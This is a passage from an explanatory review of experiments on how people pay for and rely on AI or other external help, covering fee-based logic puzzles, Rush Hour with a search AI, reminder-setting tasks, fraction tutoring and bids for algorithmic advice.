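| Solo share (α_solo) | 0.125 | 0.002 to 0.246 |
| Number of requests (second version) | 0.0004 | −0.122 to 0.124 |

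Most people improved, and those who started with lower ability improved more, perhaps because they had more room to do so. People with a higher solo share also improved more. The number of requests made no difference.

The researchers expressed all these measures in standard deviations, the typical distance from the average. A person whose solo share is one standard deviation above average gains 0.125 more than the average gain of 0.668, or a little under a fifth more. The researchers calculate that one extra minute of independent work out of the 20 goes with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter response times in the third phase.

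If solo share is what matters, a fee per object targets the wrong behaviour, because a player who asks immediately pays as much as one who struggles first. The fee could still help indirectly if raising it makes people ask later, as the theory predicts.

The evidence for this contrast is weak, though. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for the number of requests. When the researchers added the two fee groups to the model, the estimate for solo share fell to 0.114 and its interval (−0.017 to 0.245) included zero.

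The researchers also tested how well each version of the model predicted results for new people. They fitted the model to four-fifths of the participants, predicted the third-phase results of the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted everyone's results. The version with solo share predicted best, averaging −2.661 per person, where a score closer to zero is better. The version with requests averaged −2.685, and a version that assumed the same change for everybody averaged −2.734. Each average had a standard error of about 0.09, and the researchers call the differences modest.

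Another weakness is that solo share hardly varies among the 75 of 124 participants who never asked for help (42 had no button, and 33 had one but didn't use it). The estimate must therefore depend mostly on the 49 who did ask and how they compare with everyone else.

Most importantly, the researchers didn't randomise solo share. Their model adjusts for ability in the first phase but not for boredom, tiredness or lack of interest, any of which could make someone press the button early and also do badly later. Learning could also raise solo share, rather than the reverse, because a person who works out a good method during the second phase will need less help from then on. Wu, Belem and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association.

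The experiment randomised the fee, but the fee's effect on learning remains unclear. Compared with having no AI, the estimated effect on the change in ability was −0.084 for the lower fee (interval −0.399 to 0.225) and 0.062 for the higher fee (interval −0.238 to 0.359). Both intervals include a sizeable benefit and a sizeable harm. The estimates also hold solo share constant, so they leave out the most likely way for a fee to affect learning, which is by making people work alone for longer.

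A cleaner test would assign people to get help early or late. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, did this with a free chatbot and 393 people, who wrote an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer over polluted water. With 30 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot only for the last third of the time averaged 5.77 and those who had it only for the first third averaged 4.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 10 minutes, early access was clearly better, with an average of 3.80 against 1.86 for late access. So working alone first may help only when there is enough time for it. The essay scores don't show what people could do later without the chatbot.

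### Paying only for solved puzzles

The group's earlier experiment charged for help differently. Of its 132 participants, 42 had no AI. The others could ask the AI for help once per puzzle, for a fee of 0.2 points that the researchers deducted only if the player went on to solve the puzzle. Each request revealed one object to 47 of these players and three objects to the other 43. As in the later experiment, a solved puzzle earned one point and the AI was always right.

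That last rule makes the expected fee for help lower than the stated fee. A player who has an even chance of solving the puzzle with help would pay 0.1 points on average, because half the time they would pay nothing. The figures in the table, which are also calculations, show how the expected fee depends on the chance of success.

| Chance of solving the puzzle with help | Expected fee | Per object, if one revealed | Per object, if three revealed |
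|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 points | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.15 points | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.20 points | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The refund also changes who should ask. With help, the player keeps 0.8 points for a solved puzzle instead of 1, so asking increases the expected bonus only if the chance of success with help is more than 1.25 times the chance without it. Someone who would solve the puzzle alone 20% of the time needs help to raise this above 25%. Someone who would solve it 60% of the time needs more than 75%, and someone who would solve it more than 80% of the time can't gain from asking even if help guarantees success. With the same fee and no refund, all of them would need an increase of more than 20 percentage points. The refund makes asking more worthwhile for weaker players, who may also have the most to gain from practice.

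One group got much more help than the other for the same fee. Six objects can stand in 720 orders. Revealing one object's position leaves 120, and revealing three leaves six. Players also had two attempts at each puzzle, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place. With three positions revealed, that feedback could be enough to find the answer with little use of the clues.

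The single object the AI revealed sometimes told participants nothing new. For example, a clue might already state that an object came first, and the AI might then reveal the same thing. Someone who paid for this got accurate information but was still worse off. Judged by overall benefit, people can therefore over-rely even on an AI that never makes a mistake. Participants seem to have noticed the difference in quality, since they rated the one-object help 3.44 out of 5 for helpfulness and the three-object help 4.00.

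Even so, people with one-object help asked for it on 22% of puzzles. In the three-object group, weaker players asked on 37% of puzzles and stronger ones on 22%, or roughly 30% overall. Tripling the number of objects per request cut the price of each object to a third but raised the share of puzzles with a request by only about 8 percentage points. The three-object group had about four times as many objects revealed, mainly because each request revealed three. Players could not choose how many objects a request revealed, so these figures don't show how much help they would have bought at each price.

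In both experiments, a large minority never asked for help. They made up 30 of the 90 people with access in the earlier experiment (calculated by subtraction) and 33 of 82 in the later fee experiment. The fees, the amount of help and the rule on repeated requests all differed between the two, so the gap isn't reliable evidence about the effect of price.

### Light users, heavy users and weaker players

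To examine later performance, Wu and colleagues divided the AI users in the earlier experiment into 36 light users, who asked for help on up to 40% of puzzles, and 24 heavy users, who asked more often. They matched each user with a participant who never used AI but had similar speed and accuracy in the first phase. The matching removes one explanation for any later difference, that heavy users were weaker from the start.

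In the final phase, without help, heavy users took 115.54 seconds a puzzle and placed 4.15 objects correctly, while their matched partners took 78.31 seconds and placed 4.99. These averages work out to roughly 2.2 correct objects a minute for heavy users and 3.8 for their partners. Light users were about as fast as their partners and slightly more accurate, at 4.95 objects against 4.61, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

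The gap for heavy users is large, but it is based on only 24 people, and matching can account only for what the researchers measured. If two people start with identical scores and one then loses interest, that person will probably press the button more in the second phase and try less hard in the third. This would produce the same results even if the help did no harm. The matched comparison therefore suggests that heavy use is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a fee high enough to turn heavy users into light ones would make them learn more.

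Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but the differences between them are smaller and less certain. People with three-object help had higher reward rates than the group without AI while they had the help (p below 0.10), but afterwards the two groups' rates were about the same. People with one-object help did no better than the group without AI while they had the help, and did worse afterwards (p = 0.08).

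Wu and colleagues suggest that the single object interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier. Average solo share was 0.95 in the group without AI and 0.85 in the one-object group, but only 0.65 on the puzzles where people in the latter group asked for help. They also got fewer objects right on those puzzles than on the ones they did alone. But people tend to ask about the puzzles they find hardest, so we would expect lower accuracy on them. And because no group had free help, the experiment can't show whether the information itself interrupted people or the decision about paying for it did.

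The effect of three-object help seemed to depend on initial ability. The researchers split participants at the median reward rate from the first phase. Among those without AI, the stronger half later placed 4.82 correct objects a minute and the weaker half 3.36, a gap of 1.46. Among those with three-object help, the figures were 5.19 and 2.63, a gap of 2.56. Each half of the three-object group had only about 21 people, so a few unusual players could account for much of the difference.

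The weaker half of players also asked for help more often and sooner, with an average solo share of 0.81 compared with 0.91 for the stronger half. This fits the idea that they missed practice they needed. It also fits their incentives, since they had more to gain from each request and the refund protected them if they failed anyway. A fee meant to protect learning would have to discourage the requests that bring these players the largest immediate benefit.

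Weaker players with three-object help also seemed more confident than their results justified. They averaged 4.37 out of 5 when asked after the game whether they had found a strategy, compared with 4.04 for stronger players in the same group. Without AI, weaker and stronger players gave almost the same answers, averaging 4.13 and 4.06. These differences are small and come from a single survey question, but they matter for charging because overconfident people may refuse help that is worth its fee.

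## When people ask and how much they buy: sliding-block puzzles

In both logic-puzzle experiments, each request brought a fixed amount of help, but players in the sliding-block experiment, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, could choose how much to buy. They played Rush Hour, in which cars and trucks on a six-by-six board can slide only forwards or backwards, and the player tries to clear a path for a red car to leave.

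The researchers recruited 66 people online and randomly assigned 22 to each of three groups. One group had no AI. People in the second group could press a button whenever they wanted help, and chose how many moves the AI would make. People in the third group set a timer, in seconds, before they saw each puzzle. If they did nothing for that long, the AI took over and made the number of moves they had set. Selecting or moving a piece restarted the timer. People in either AI group could stop the AI partway.

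Everyone began each puzzle with $3. They lost 1 cent per second and 5 cents for each move the AI made, so someone working alone had 300 seconds. Anyone who ran out of money went on to the next puzzle. After some practice and two puzzles without AI to measure their ability, participants played five more: one beginner, two intermediate and two advanced.

Participants received a base payment of $4 plus a bonus equal to the average amount they had left across seven puzzles, so each cent left from the $3 on one puzzle added only a seventh of a cent to their pay. An AI move therefore cost them about 0.7 cents. The value of time shrank by the same factor, so the best way to save money stayed the same, but participants had less reason to make the effort.

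### How the AI finds its moves

The AI was a conventional search program that used breadth-first search. The program lists every position that is one move away from the current one, then every new position that is two moves away, and so on until it reaches one that solves the puzzle. It finishes all the positions at one distance before it starts on the next, so the first solution it finds is as short as possible. It then traces its path back to the start and plays those moves.

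Every move a player buys therefore leaves exactly one fewer move to make. As in the logic puzzles, accepting the AI's help could never be over-reliance by the accuracy standard. But the program starts from wherever the player has left the pieces, so someone who has gone five moves in the wrong direction may have to pay 25 cents to have the AI undo them. That could explain why one player complained that the AI "typically just redid moves I'd already made".

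The definition of a move also matters. *Solving Rush Hour, the Puzzle* (Fogleman, 2018) distinguishes moves from steps, which are slides of a single square. A car that slides three squares makes one move but three steps. The hardest possible Rush Hour position takes 51 moves, but the longest puzzle in the experiment took 55, so the researchers must have counted steps. A slide of three squares therefore cost 15 cents.

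### The break-even point

The AI took half a second to select a car and half a second to move it, and it didn't need to select the same car again for consecutive moves. Each move therefore cost 5 cents in fees and between half a cent and 1 cent in time. A person's own moves cost only time. Buying a move leaves more money than working it out if

t > 5.5 to 6 seconds,

where t is the average time the person needs to get one move closer to the solution. This is the threshold rule for a case in which the AI is always right and the clock charges people for being slow.

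The value of t includes time lost to mistakes. Someone who moves every two seconds but gets one move closer only once in every four moves has a t of 8 seconds and should buy, while someone who moves every four seconds and never makes a mistake should not. The six-second threshold is for a slide of one square. For a slide of three squares, the AI needs two seconds and charges 15 cents, so a player who can work out that slide in less than 17 seconds does better alone.

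Many players are slow while they work out which vehicle is in the way and fast once they can see the rest of the solution. The cheapest approach for them would be to buy moves during the slow stretches and make the rest themselves. By these calculations, players could buy the whole solution to some puzzles but not to the longest ones.

| Shortest solution | Fees | Time cost of the AI's moves | Left from $3 |
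|---|---|---|---|
| 18 moves | $0.90 | 9 to 18 cents | $1.92 to $2.01 |
| 49 moves | $2.45 | 25 to 49 cents | 6 to 30 cents |
| 55 moves | $2.75 | 28 to 55 cents | Not affordable |

Even with the 49-move puzzle, a player had to decide quickly. If the AI took a full second per move, anyone who thought for more than six seconds before asking could no longer afford the whole solution. The researchers say the AI's speed put some puzzles out of reach, but the fee was the greater obstacle. Without the fee, the AI could have finished the 55-move puzzle in less than a minute.

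To finish that puzzle, players had to make some of the moves themselves, faster than the break-even speed. Suppose an AI move costs the full 6 cents and the player needs 3 seconds for each useful move. Each useful move the player makes then saves 3 cents. Buying all 55 moves would cost $3.30, which is 30 cents too much, so the player must make at least ten. A player who needs 6 seconds or more for each useful move can't finish with any mix of their own moves and the AI's.

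Participants couldn't do these sums while they played. They didn't know how long each solution was, and had used the AI on only one practice puzzle before the main ones began.

### When they asked and how much they bought

People with the button used it on 77 of their 110 puzzles, or 70%. The timer brought in the AI on 75 of 109 (one puzzle's records were missing), or 69%. On puzzles where people had help, the AI made an average of 24.2 moves in the button group and 21.1 in the timer group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those moves cost an average of $1.21 and $1.05, each more than a third of the budget.

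The researchers report an average of about six moves per request in both groups. They averaged the requests within each puzzle and then averaged the puzzles, so a puzzle with one large request counts as much as a puzzle with a dozen small ones. The button group made 510 requests, between six and seven per assisted puzzle, and dividing all the AI's moves in that group by its requests gives about 3.7 moves per request. So people usually bought help in small amounts and came back for more. That fits the theory's prediction that a per-unit fee gives people no reason to bundle their requests, although the study had no flat-fee group for comparison.

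Button users seem to have asked for help when they were stuck. The typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of their other pauses on the same puzzle. They may have spent part of that pause choosing the number of moves and pressing the button, but this is unlikely to account for all of it. The researchers suggest that people followed a simple rule of thumb, buying help when progress stalled, rather than comparing costs at every point.

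The average pause before help was 4.7 seconds in the button group and 7.3 in the timer group (p = 0.009). Before seeing the puzzle, people in the timer group chose how long they would wait for help. They also had to wait again before each new round of help, whereas people with the button could ask twice in a row. The longer average pause therefore doesn't show that the timer group was more patient when stuck.

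Whether 4.7 seconds was too short depends on what more thinking would have achieved. Suppose a move takes one second to make once the player has found it. Finding one useful move then saves about 5 cents over buying it. Another second of thought costs 1 cent, so it is worthwhile if the chance of finding the move is more than one in five. If that second would reveal the next six moves, success saves about 30 cents, and a chance of one in 30 is enough. A player who plans ahead should therefore think much longer before buying than one who looks for a single move at a time.

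### What the help achieved

People with AI made more precise moves. Precision here is progress towards the solution divided by the total number of moves, so someone who makes 20 moves and gets 10 moves closer has a precision of 0.5. The control group's odds were a little under half those of either AI group. If precision were 0.60 with AI, for instance, this odds ratio would put it at about 0.42 without AI.

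Precision can rise even if people don't play better themselves. If the person who made those 20 moves then buys 20 more from the AI, they have made 40 moves and got 30 moves closer, which raises their precision to 0.75.

The extra precision didn't lead to more progress by the end of the puzzle, when the three groups were almost indistinguishable (p = 0.93). But many people solved their puzzles completely, which left little room for a difference. On three of the five puzzles, one of the AI groups was ahead for part of the time. On the 55-move puzzle, people with the button led the control group for most of the time between 40 and 250 seconds. They seem to have started faster by spending money that they needed later.

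People without AI had more money left. The odds ratio was 1.56 compared with the timer group (p = 0.049) and 1.50 compared with the button group (p = 0.080). Only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level, but the two estimates are almost the same, and the AI groups did not differ detectably from each other (p = 0.96). These results therefore don't show that only the timer costs people money.

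If people with AI kept $1 of their $3, for example, these odds ratios would mean that people without AI kept about $1.30. Over five puzzles, that difference would have reduced the final bonus by about 21 cents.

### Whether they bought too much

There is a good argument that people relied too much on the help, judged by the money they had left. Someone with the button can ignore it and play as if they were in the control group, so a well-informed person who cared only about the money left would end up with at least as much, on average, as someone without the button. If access to paid help really did leave people with less, some of them must have bought moves that cost more than they saved. Differences between buyers and non-buyers can't explain a gap between the groups, because people were assigned to them at random.

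The evidence for this effect is weak. One p-value is just below 0.05 and the other is above it, in an experiment with 22 people per group and several measures of performance. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one or greatly overestimated it. They also found no difference between the groups in progress per dollar spent (p = 0.47), which heavy overspending on help should have affected.

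Even if the loss was real, it wasn't necessarily a mistake in terms of overall benefit. Spending 30 cents of the budget to avoid a frustrating minute reduced the bonus by only about 4 cents, and plenty of people would accept that. Some may also have wanted to see the puzzle solved, which affected the bonus only by stopping the clock.

The number of moves people bought is an even weaker measure of over-reliance. Help was in effect free for players who were going to run out of money anyway, because they would have lost the same money as time passed. Buying it was sensible if it offered any chance of finishing. These purchases can't explain why the AI groups had less money left, though, because players who would have failed alone would have ended with nothing anyway.

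The researchers propose another explanation: people see the AI make progress, come to trust it and then buy more help than they should. People who used more help did rate the AI higher for competence, helpfulness and teamwork. But they rated it only after the last puzzle, so it is just as possible that people who thought highly of the AI from the start bought more help. How much money people had left was unrelated to any of their ratings. Their opinion of the AI seems to have reflected how much it helped them and how far they got, but not what it cost.

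### How people felt about the button and the timer

Few participants seem to have thought about the fee. None of the comments the researchers quote from people with AI mentions the 5 cents, although several people complained that the AI was slow. Yet the time it took to move cost them at most a fifth of the fee. Others were annoyed by moves that looked pointless, and one suspected the AI of choosing wrong moves "on purpose". The shortest solutions often involve moving a vehicle away from where it will eventually need to go, so a good move can look like a waste of money to someone who can't see the plan.

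Five participants wanted the AI to explain its moves. One asked for a commentary "so you can pick up where it left off". Explanations might also have saved money, because people paid for the time they paused between the AI stopping and the next move. This pause averaged 4.4 seconds in the button group and 5.3 in the timer group.

On a seven-point scale, the timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0, compared with 4.1 in the button group, and the quality and sufficiency of its help at 4.8, compared with 3.8. Neither difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Having the button or the timer could have affected both of these, so the adjusted results are less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups.

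A timer may feel easier because asking for help takes work. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), which describes a writing tool that offers help both on request and after a period of inactivity, notes that people must first recognise that they are in difficulty and then put it into words. With a timer, people don't have to decide when to ask, but if they think for too long they buy about six moves, at a cost of roughly 31 cents, unless they stop the AI. Someone with a button who stops to think pays only for the time. Participants didn't describe the timer as a loss of control, and two people with the button said they would like the AI to step in when they were struggling. One person with the timer wanted a button.

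Fifteen of the 22 people in the control group said they would have liked small nudges or clues, often just one move. One said that hints "take away the satisfaction" of solving the puzzle, and another wanted to hand over the whole puzzle when stuck. People who had the help button got more help than a nudge because they kept going back to it. Ten of the 12 control participants who planned their moves systematically preferred help on demand, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted help to appear after failed attempts.

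### Whether the price itself mattered

Every player faced the same prices, so the experiment can't show how price changes people's behaviour. Players might have bought just as many moves at 10 cents, or twice as many for free. Cutting the fee to 2 cents would have lowered the break-even point to between 2.5 and 3 seconds. Finding out whether players would have noticed would take an experiment that varied the fee, as Wu and colleagues did with their logic puzzles.

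Psychologists were studying such purchases well before chatbots. In *Effects of the Advisor and Environment on Requesting and Complying With Automated Advice*, Sutherland, Harteveld and Young (2016) treated asking for advice and following it as two separate behaviours. Young had earlier supervised three experiments, completed by 2012, on how people decide whether to pay for an expert's advice. Participants could also rely on a cue from the environment, whose reliability varied. The right choice depended on how predictable the environment was, how accurate the expert was and how much the advice cost.

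People asked too often when the expert was more accurate and the environment less predictable, and too rarely in the opposite conditions. They took little notice of the cost, which made both mistakes worse. Results from the logic puzzles suggest that people are much more sensitive to cost, but that evidence is too weak to be conclusive.

When help is free, people can also ask for more help they don't need if the source is more accurate. In *Is it auto or manual?*, people judged the motion of dots on a screen and could ask an algorithm for a recommendation. They were right about 95% of the time on easy trials and 55% on hard ones. When the algorithm was right 80% of the time rather than 70%, they asked for more recommendations on the easy trials, even though they were much more accurate than it was on those trials.

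Experience may help people buy help more sensibly. In the experiments Young supervised, people who had to consult the expert on every training trial relied on it more later and paid attention mainly to the expert's qualities. People who trained with only the environmental cue relied on the expert less and paid attention mainly to the environment. Those who had to use both the expert and the cue made better decisions and took both into account. By that standard, the Rush Hour players' preparation was unbalanced, because they did three puzzles alone and only one with the AI.

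## Measuring too much help against a calculated optimum: the reminder experiments

Researchers couldn't tell whether the puzzle players bought too much help just by counting how much they bought, because two people who ask equally often may need very different amounts.

Psychologists who study memory had the same problem with reminders. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers counted how often people set reminders. People set more when they had three things to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. Unaided memory was also worse in those conditions, so people were adjusting in the right direction, but they might still have set too many reminders or too few.

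A later comparison of age groups shows that the number of reminders people set can be a misleading measure of over-reliance. Older adults set more reminders than younger adults, but they also remembered less without them. Once the researchers accounted for this, the older group showed no significant bias, while the younger group used reminders more often than was worthwhile.

### The optimal reminders task

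That comparison used a task that Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, and five colleagues published in 2020. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) explain how the task works.

The player sees six numbered circles in a box on a screen and drags them to the bottom in numerical order. Whenever one leaves the box, the next number in the sequence takes its place, until the player has moved 25 circles. Ten of the 25 are targets. A target first appears in the colour of one of the other three sides, then fades to yellow after two seconds. The player must drag it to the matching side, but only when its turn comes. If the 7 appears in blue, for example, the player must move 2 to 6 first and then remember to drag the 7 to the blue side.

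The player can remember this or set a reminder by dragging the circle close to the correct side as soon as it appears. The circle then stays there until its turn. Several targets are usually waiting at once, so people remember only 50% to 60% of them unaided, compared with about 96% with reminders.

Before some trials, the player chooses whether to use memory or reminders for the whole trial. Each correct target earns 10 points from memory but only 1 to 9 points with reminders, depending on the trial. The difference is an explicit cost of using reminders. If reminders earn 7 points, the player gives up 3 points for each correct target. As in Wu and colleagues' earlier puzzle experiment, this cost applies only when people succeed.

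On the remaining trials, the player has no choice. Some of these forced trials require memory and others require reminders, so the researchers can measure each person's accuracy with each strategy. If they measured accuracy only when people chose a strategy, they might be comparing trials on which people felt alert with trials on which people felt tired.

The two options are equally good when they bring the same expected number of points. The reward at which this happens is the optimal indifference point:

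optimal indifference point = 10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders

Someone who gets 60% of targets right from memory and 95% with reminders has an optimal indifference point of 10 × 0.60 / 0.95, or about 6.3. The table shows what this person can expect to earn per target.

| Reward for a correct target with reminders | Expected points with reminders | Expected points from memory | Better choice |
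|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.80 | 6 | Memory |
| 5 | 4.75 | 6 | Memory |
| 6 | 5.70 | 6 | Memory |
| 7 | 6.65 | 6 | Reminders |
| 8 | 7.60 | 6 | Reminders |

The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the person's actual choices to find the reward at which the person is equally likely to choose either strategy. The reminder bias is the optimal indifference point minus this actual one. If the person in the table switches to reminders at 4.7 points, their bias is 1.6, and they use reminders for rewards of 5 and 6 points even though memory would earn more. A negative bias means the person uses too few reminders.

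The standard here is the number of points earned. It takes account of both accuracy and the fee, but leaves out the effort of remembering. It also makes some mistakes look larger than they are. Over nine choice trials, with rewards from 1 to 9, the person in the table could earn 588 points by choosing perfectly. A bias of 1.6 would cost them only 15.5 points, less than 3% of the total, because they choose wrongly only where the two options are nearly equal. (Real players don't switch at an exact point, so they lose somewhat more.)

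### How far people overuse reminders

Most studies with this task have found that people use too many reminders on average. The largest of those described here, *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025), tested 600 people, who remembered 59.2% of targets unaided and 96.1% with reminders. Their average bias was 0.52 points, about a fifth of the typical spread between people (d = 0.21).

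With that much spread, many people must have had no bias or a negative one. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten people used fewer reminders than would have earned them the most points. Some of the spread comes from measuring each person's accuracy on only a few trials. Still, using too few reminders can hurt performance. In the original experiments, according to Gilbert and colleagues, people forgot roughly 45% of targets when relying on memory and about 5% when using reminders.

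People who benefited most from reminders tended to accept a lower reward for using them. The correlation between the optimal and actual indifference points was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers exclude anyone who chose reminders more often when doing so earned less, because this suggests random or irrational choices. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, excluded 36 of 506 people for this reason in one experiment. The method is therefore better at showing the reward at which people switch than at showing how many respond to price at all.

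### Underconfidence and training

People overuse reminders partly because they underestimate their memory. In the 600-person study, participants expected to remember 3.64 percentage points fewer targets than they did. More underconfident people tended to have a larger reminder bias, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.2 between confidence relative to accuracy and reminder bias).

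Even that correlation is hard to interpret because, as Ngai and Gilbert point out, researchers calculate both measures from the same accuracy score. Someone who gets lucky on the forced memory trials will appear both underconfident and too reliant on reminders. Ngai and Gilbert therefore tested whether confidence predicted people's actual switching point after allowing for their optimal one. Less confident people used more reminders in most groups, including all four in the larger experiment.

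If underconfidence causes people to overuse reminders, correcting it should reduce the overuse. Engeler and Gilbert tested this with 116 people. Before each forced trial, half predicted how many targets they would get right, and afterwards they learned how accurate the prediction was. The training made their beliefs about their performance more accurate. The untrained group underestimated their unaided memory by 14.6 percentage points and their accuracy with reminders by 5.9, while the trained group was off by only 0.8 and 1.6.

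By a rough calculation from these averages, the untrained group would have switched at about 3.9 points instead of 5.2 if they had acted on their beliefs, giving a bias of 1.3. Their actual bias was 1.16, so underconfidence seemed to explain all of it. By the same calculation, the trained group should have had almost no bias, but theirs was 1.64. With 58 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that training reduced the bias by about half a point, but it does show that people with accurate beliefs can still use too many reminders.

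The original 2020 experiments suggest the same thing. Easy practice and encouraging feedback made one group overconfident in their memory, yet they still overused reminders. Another group was told before choosing which strategy would probably earn more points, and their bias disappeared. Advice about the better option evidently helped more than an accurate or even flattering view of one's memory.

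Ngai and Gilbert later had more success with training. They used a revised version of the task and gave a £1 bonus to people who scored in the top half. In the first experiment, with 164 people, those who completed five rounds of prediction and feedback had an average bias of 0.81, compared with 1.60 for those without training. But in a second experiment, with 416 people, bias was higher in the fully trained group than in the untrained group (1.13 compared with 0.79).

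The training did seem to bring people closer to their own optimum in the second experiment. Their average distance from it, whether they used too many or too few reminders, was 1.99 points with full training and 2.42 without. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. If the effect is real, feedback helps some people use more reminders and others use fewer, which a uniform price can't do.

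### Pay for performance and the cost of effort

Remembering takes effort, so people might use reminders even when they know that memory would earn more points. Sachdeva and Gilbert tested this in 2020 by paying some people according to their performance. Gilbert and colleagues explain that if mistaken beliefs were the only cause of overuse, payment should make no difference, because people would already be choosing whatever they thought would earn the most points. If people were also avoiding effort, payment would give them a reason to make the effort. Payment significantly reduced the bias toward reminders but did not eliminate it.

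This is good evidence that effort matters, though money could also lead people to calculate more carefully. Engeler and Gilbert mention poor arithmetic as a possible cause of bad choices, but note that it doesn't obviously explain why people choose reminders too often. They also suggest that people may want to avoid looking stupid or may prefer a steadier score.

Under the theory of paid help, the bias could also reflect the effort of remembering. Suppose remembering a target takes effort worth λ points. The switching point, the reward at which reminders become worthwhile, then falls by λ divided by the accuracy with reminders. If accuracy is 95%, we would expect a bias of 1.28 from someone who values the effort at about 1.2 points per target. Such a person uses reminders more than would maximize their points, but not too much for their overall benefit once the saved effort is included.

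The sums involved can be tiny. The experiment with a bias of 1.28, in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022), paid people $1 for every 300 points. At that rate, 1.2 points per target is worth 0.4 cents, or 4 cents for a trial with ten targets. When pay is fixed, as in Engeler and Gilbert's experiment, choosing the easier option costs no money.

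People who set reminders to avoid effort may be saving their memory for something else, not just avoiding an unpleasant task. Gilbert's model in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) starts from the fact that short-term memory has limited room, so each item held there leaves less room for others. Setting a reminder takes a small physical action, but reminders can store a practically unlimited amount.

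### Describing the price as a loss

Fröscher and colleagues suspected that attitudes to risk were also involved. Reminders bring a nearly certain reward, whereas relying on memory is a gamble. People tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble, but will often gamble to avoid a certain loss. If this affects their use of reminders, they should use fewer when the price is presented as a loss.

In the first experiment, 141 people either earned or lost points. The average bias was 2.00 for those who earned points and 0.81 for those who lost them. The second experiment, with 300 people, was a cleaner test of wording because the outcomes were the same in both versions. For example, in one version people started each trial with nothing and earned 7 points for each correct target with reminders. In the other, they started with the full 100 points and lost 3 for each correct target with reminders. Everyone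 did both versions, and the bias was 1.28 for gains and 0.58 for losses.

A fee for AI help that people see leaving their balance may therefore discourage more use than an equally large reduction in what they earn. The puzzle experiments took fees out of a bonus or a starting budget, so their players may have bought less help than they would have if the same price had been presented as a smaller reward. But the bias toward reminders remained in both of Fröscher and colleagues' experiments, even when people faced losses and had money at stake.

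### Applying the method to AI

Reminders differ from AI help in ways that limit how far these results apply to it. A reminder works about 96% of the time, and people learn this within a few practice trials. An AI's accuracy can vary from one question to the next, so a person may need much more experience to judge when its help is worth paying for.

A reminder also leaves most of the thinking to the person, who has to understand the instruction, place the circle and carry out the action, whereas a chatbot can do the whole task. Scarampi and Gilbert found that using reminders did not affect people's unaided memory afterwards, at least in the short term, but people who had used a chatbot for fraction problems did worse when they no longer had it. A benchmark for AI help based only on points scored while the help is available could therefore set the optimal amount of help too high.

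The calculation would transfer easily to a task with clear right and wrong answers. Researchers would run forced trials, in which each person does some problems alone and others with AI, measure their accuracy each way, and then let them choose at different prices. The problems would have to be equally difficult, and people would have to learn little during the experiment, or the accuracy measured on the forced trials would soon no longer hold. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as using AI on a forced trial, since a person can ask for a hint or the whole answer.

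No published study appears to have done this. Yu and colleagues compared chatbot use with the time and effort it saved, but did not calculate an optimal price for each person. The closest attempt is by Maier and colleagues, who cite the reminder experiments as a reason to expect lower rewards to reduce reliance on AI. They had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test alone. Most had a chatbot during practice. For some of them, a correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

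By the logic of the reminder task, this points penalty is very high. If the chatbot is always right, asking for the complete answer earns more points only for someone with less than a 10% chance of solving the problem with guidance alone. People without AI solved 68% of the practice problems. Yet those who faced the penalty asked for the complete answer on 15% of problems, compared with 18% for those who had the chatbot without the penalty or any other intervention. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the penalty reduced these requests or improved scores on the later test.

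The points were worth no money, so people had little reason to give up an easy answer for them. Feedback worked better. After each problem, some people read a short description of how they had used the chatbot and what this meant for their practice. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of getting a test question right by about 50%. Maier and colleagues couldn't calculate how many of the remaining requests came from people who would otherwise have failed, because they didn't measure how each person would have done with and without the complete answer.

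## What people bid for AI advice, and how they use what they bought

In the reminder experiments, researchers inferred how much people valued help from their choices at different rewards. A bid under the BDM mechanism measures that value in a single number, because buyers pay a randomly drawn price rather than their own bid and so have a reason to bid honestly.

Suppose a forecast is worth 4 points to someone, and the price is equally likely to be any multiple of 0.1 points from 0.1 to 10. The table shows the average gain over all 100 possible prices.

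| Bid | Prices at which the person buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 to 2 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 4 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.1 to 6 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.1 to 8 | −0.04 |
| 10 | All | −1.05 |

Bidding 4, which is what the advice is worth, does best, but the penalty for a wrong bid is small. Bidding 5 instead lowers the average payoff by about 0.06 points, and a person can bid almost twice what the advice is worth before losing money overall. So if buyers as a group lose money, many of them have probably bid far too much.

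The mechanism's best-known weakness is that people find it hard to understand, as Hanaki, Mao and colleagues acknowledge in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026). Someone who mistakes it for an ordinary auction, where the winner pays the winning bid, will bid less than the advice is worth to them, to leave room for a profit. Someone who doesn't understand it at all may pick a number near the middle of the scale. To prevent these mistakes, the researchers told participants to ask themselves whether they would buy at 0.1 points, then at 0.2, and so on until the answer changed to no.

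### Bids for stock forecasts

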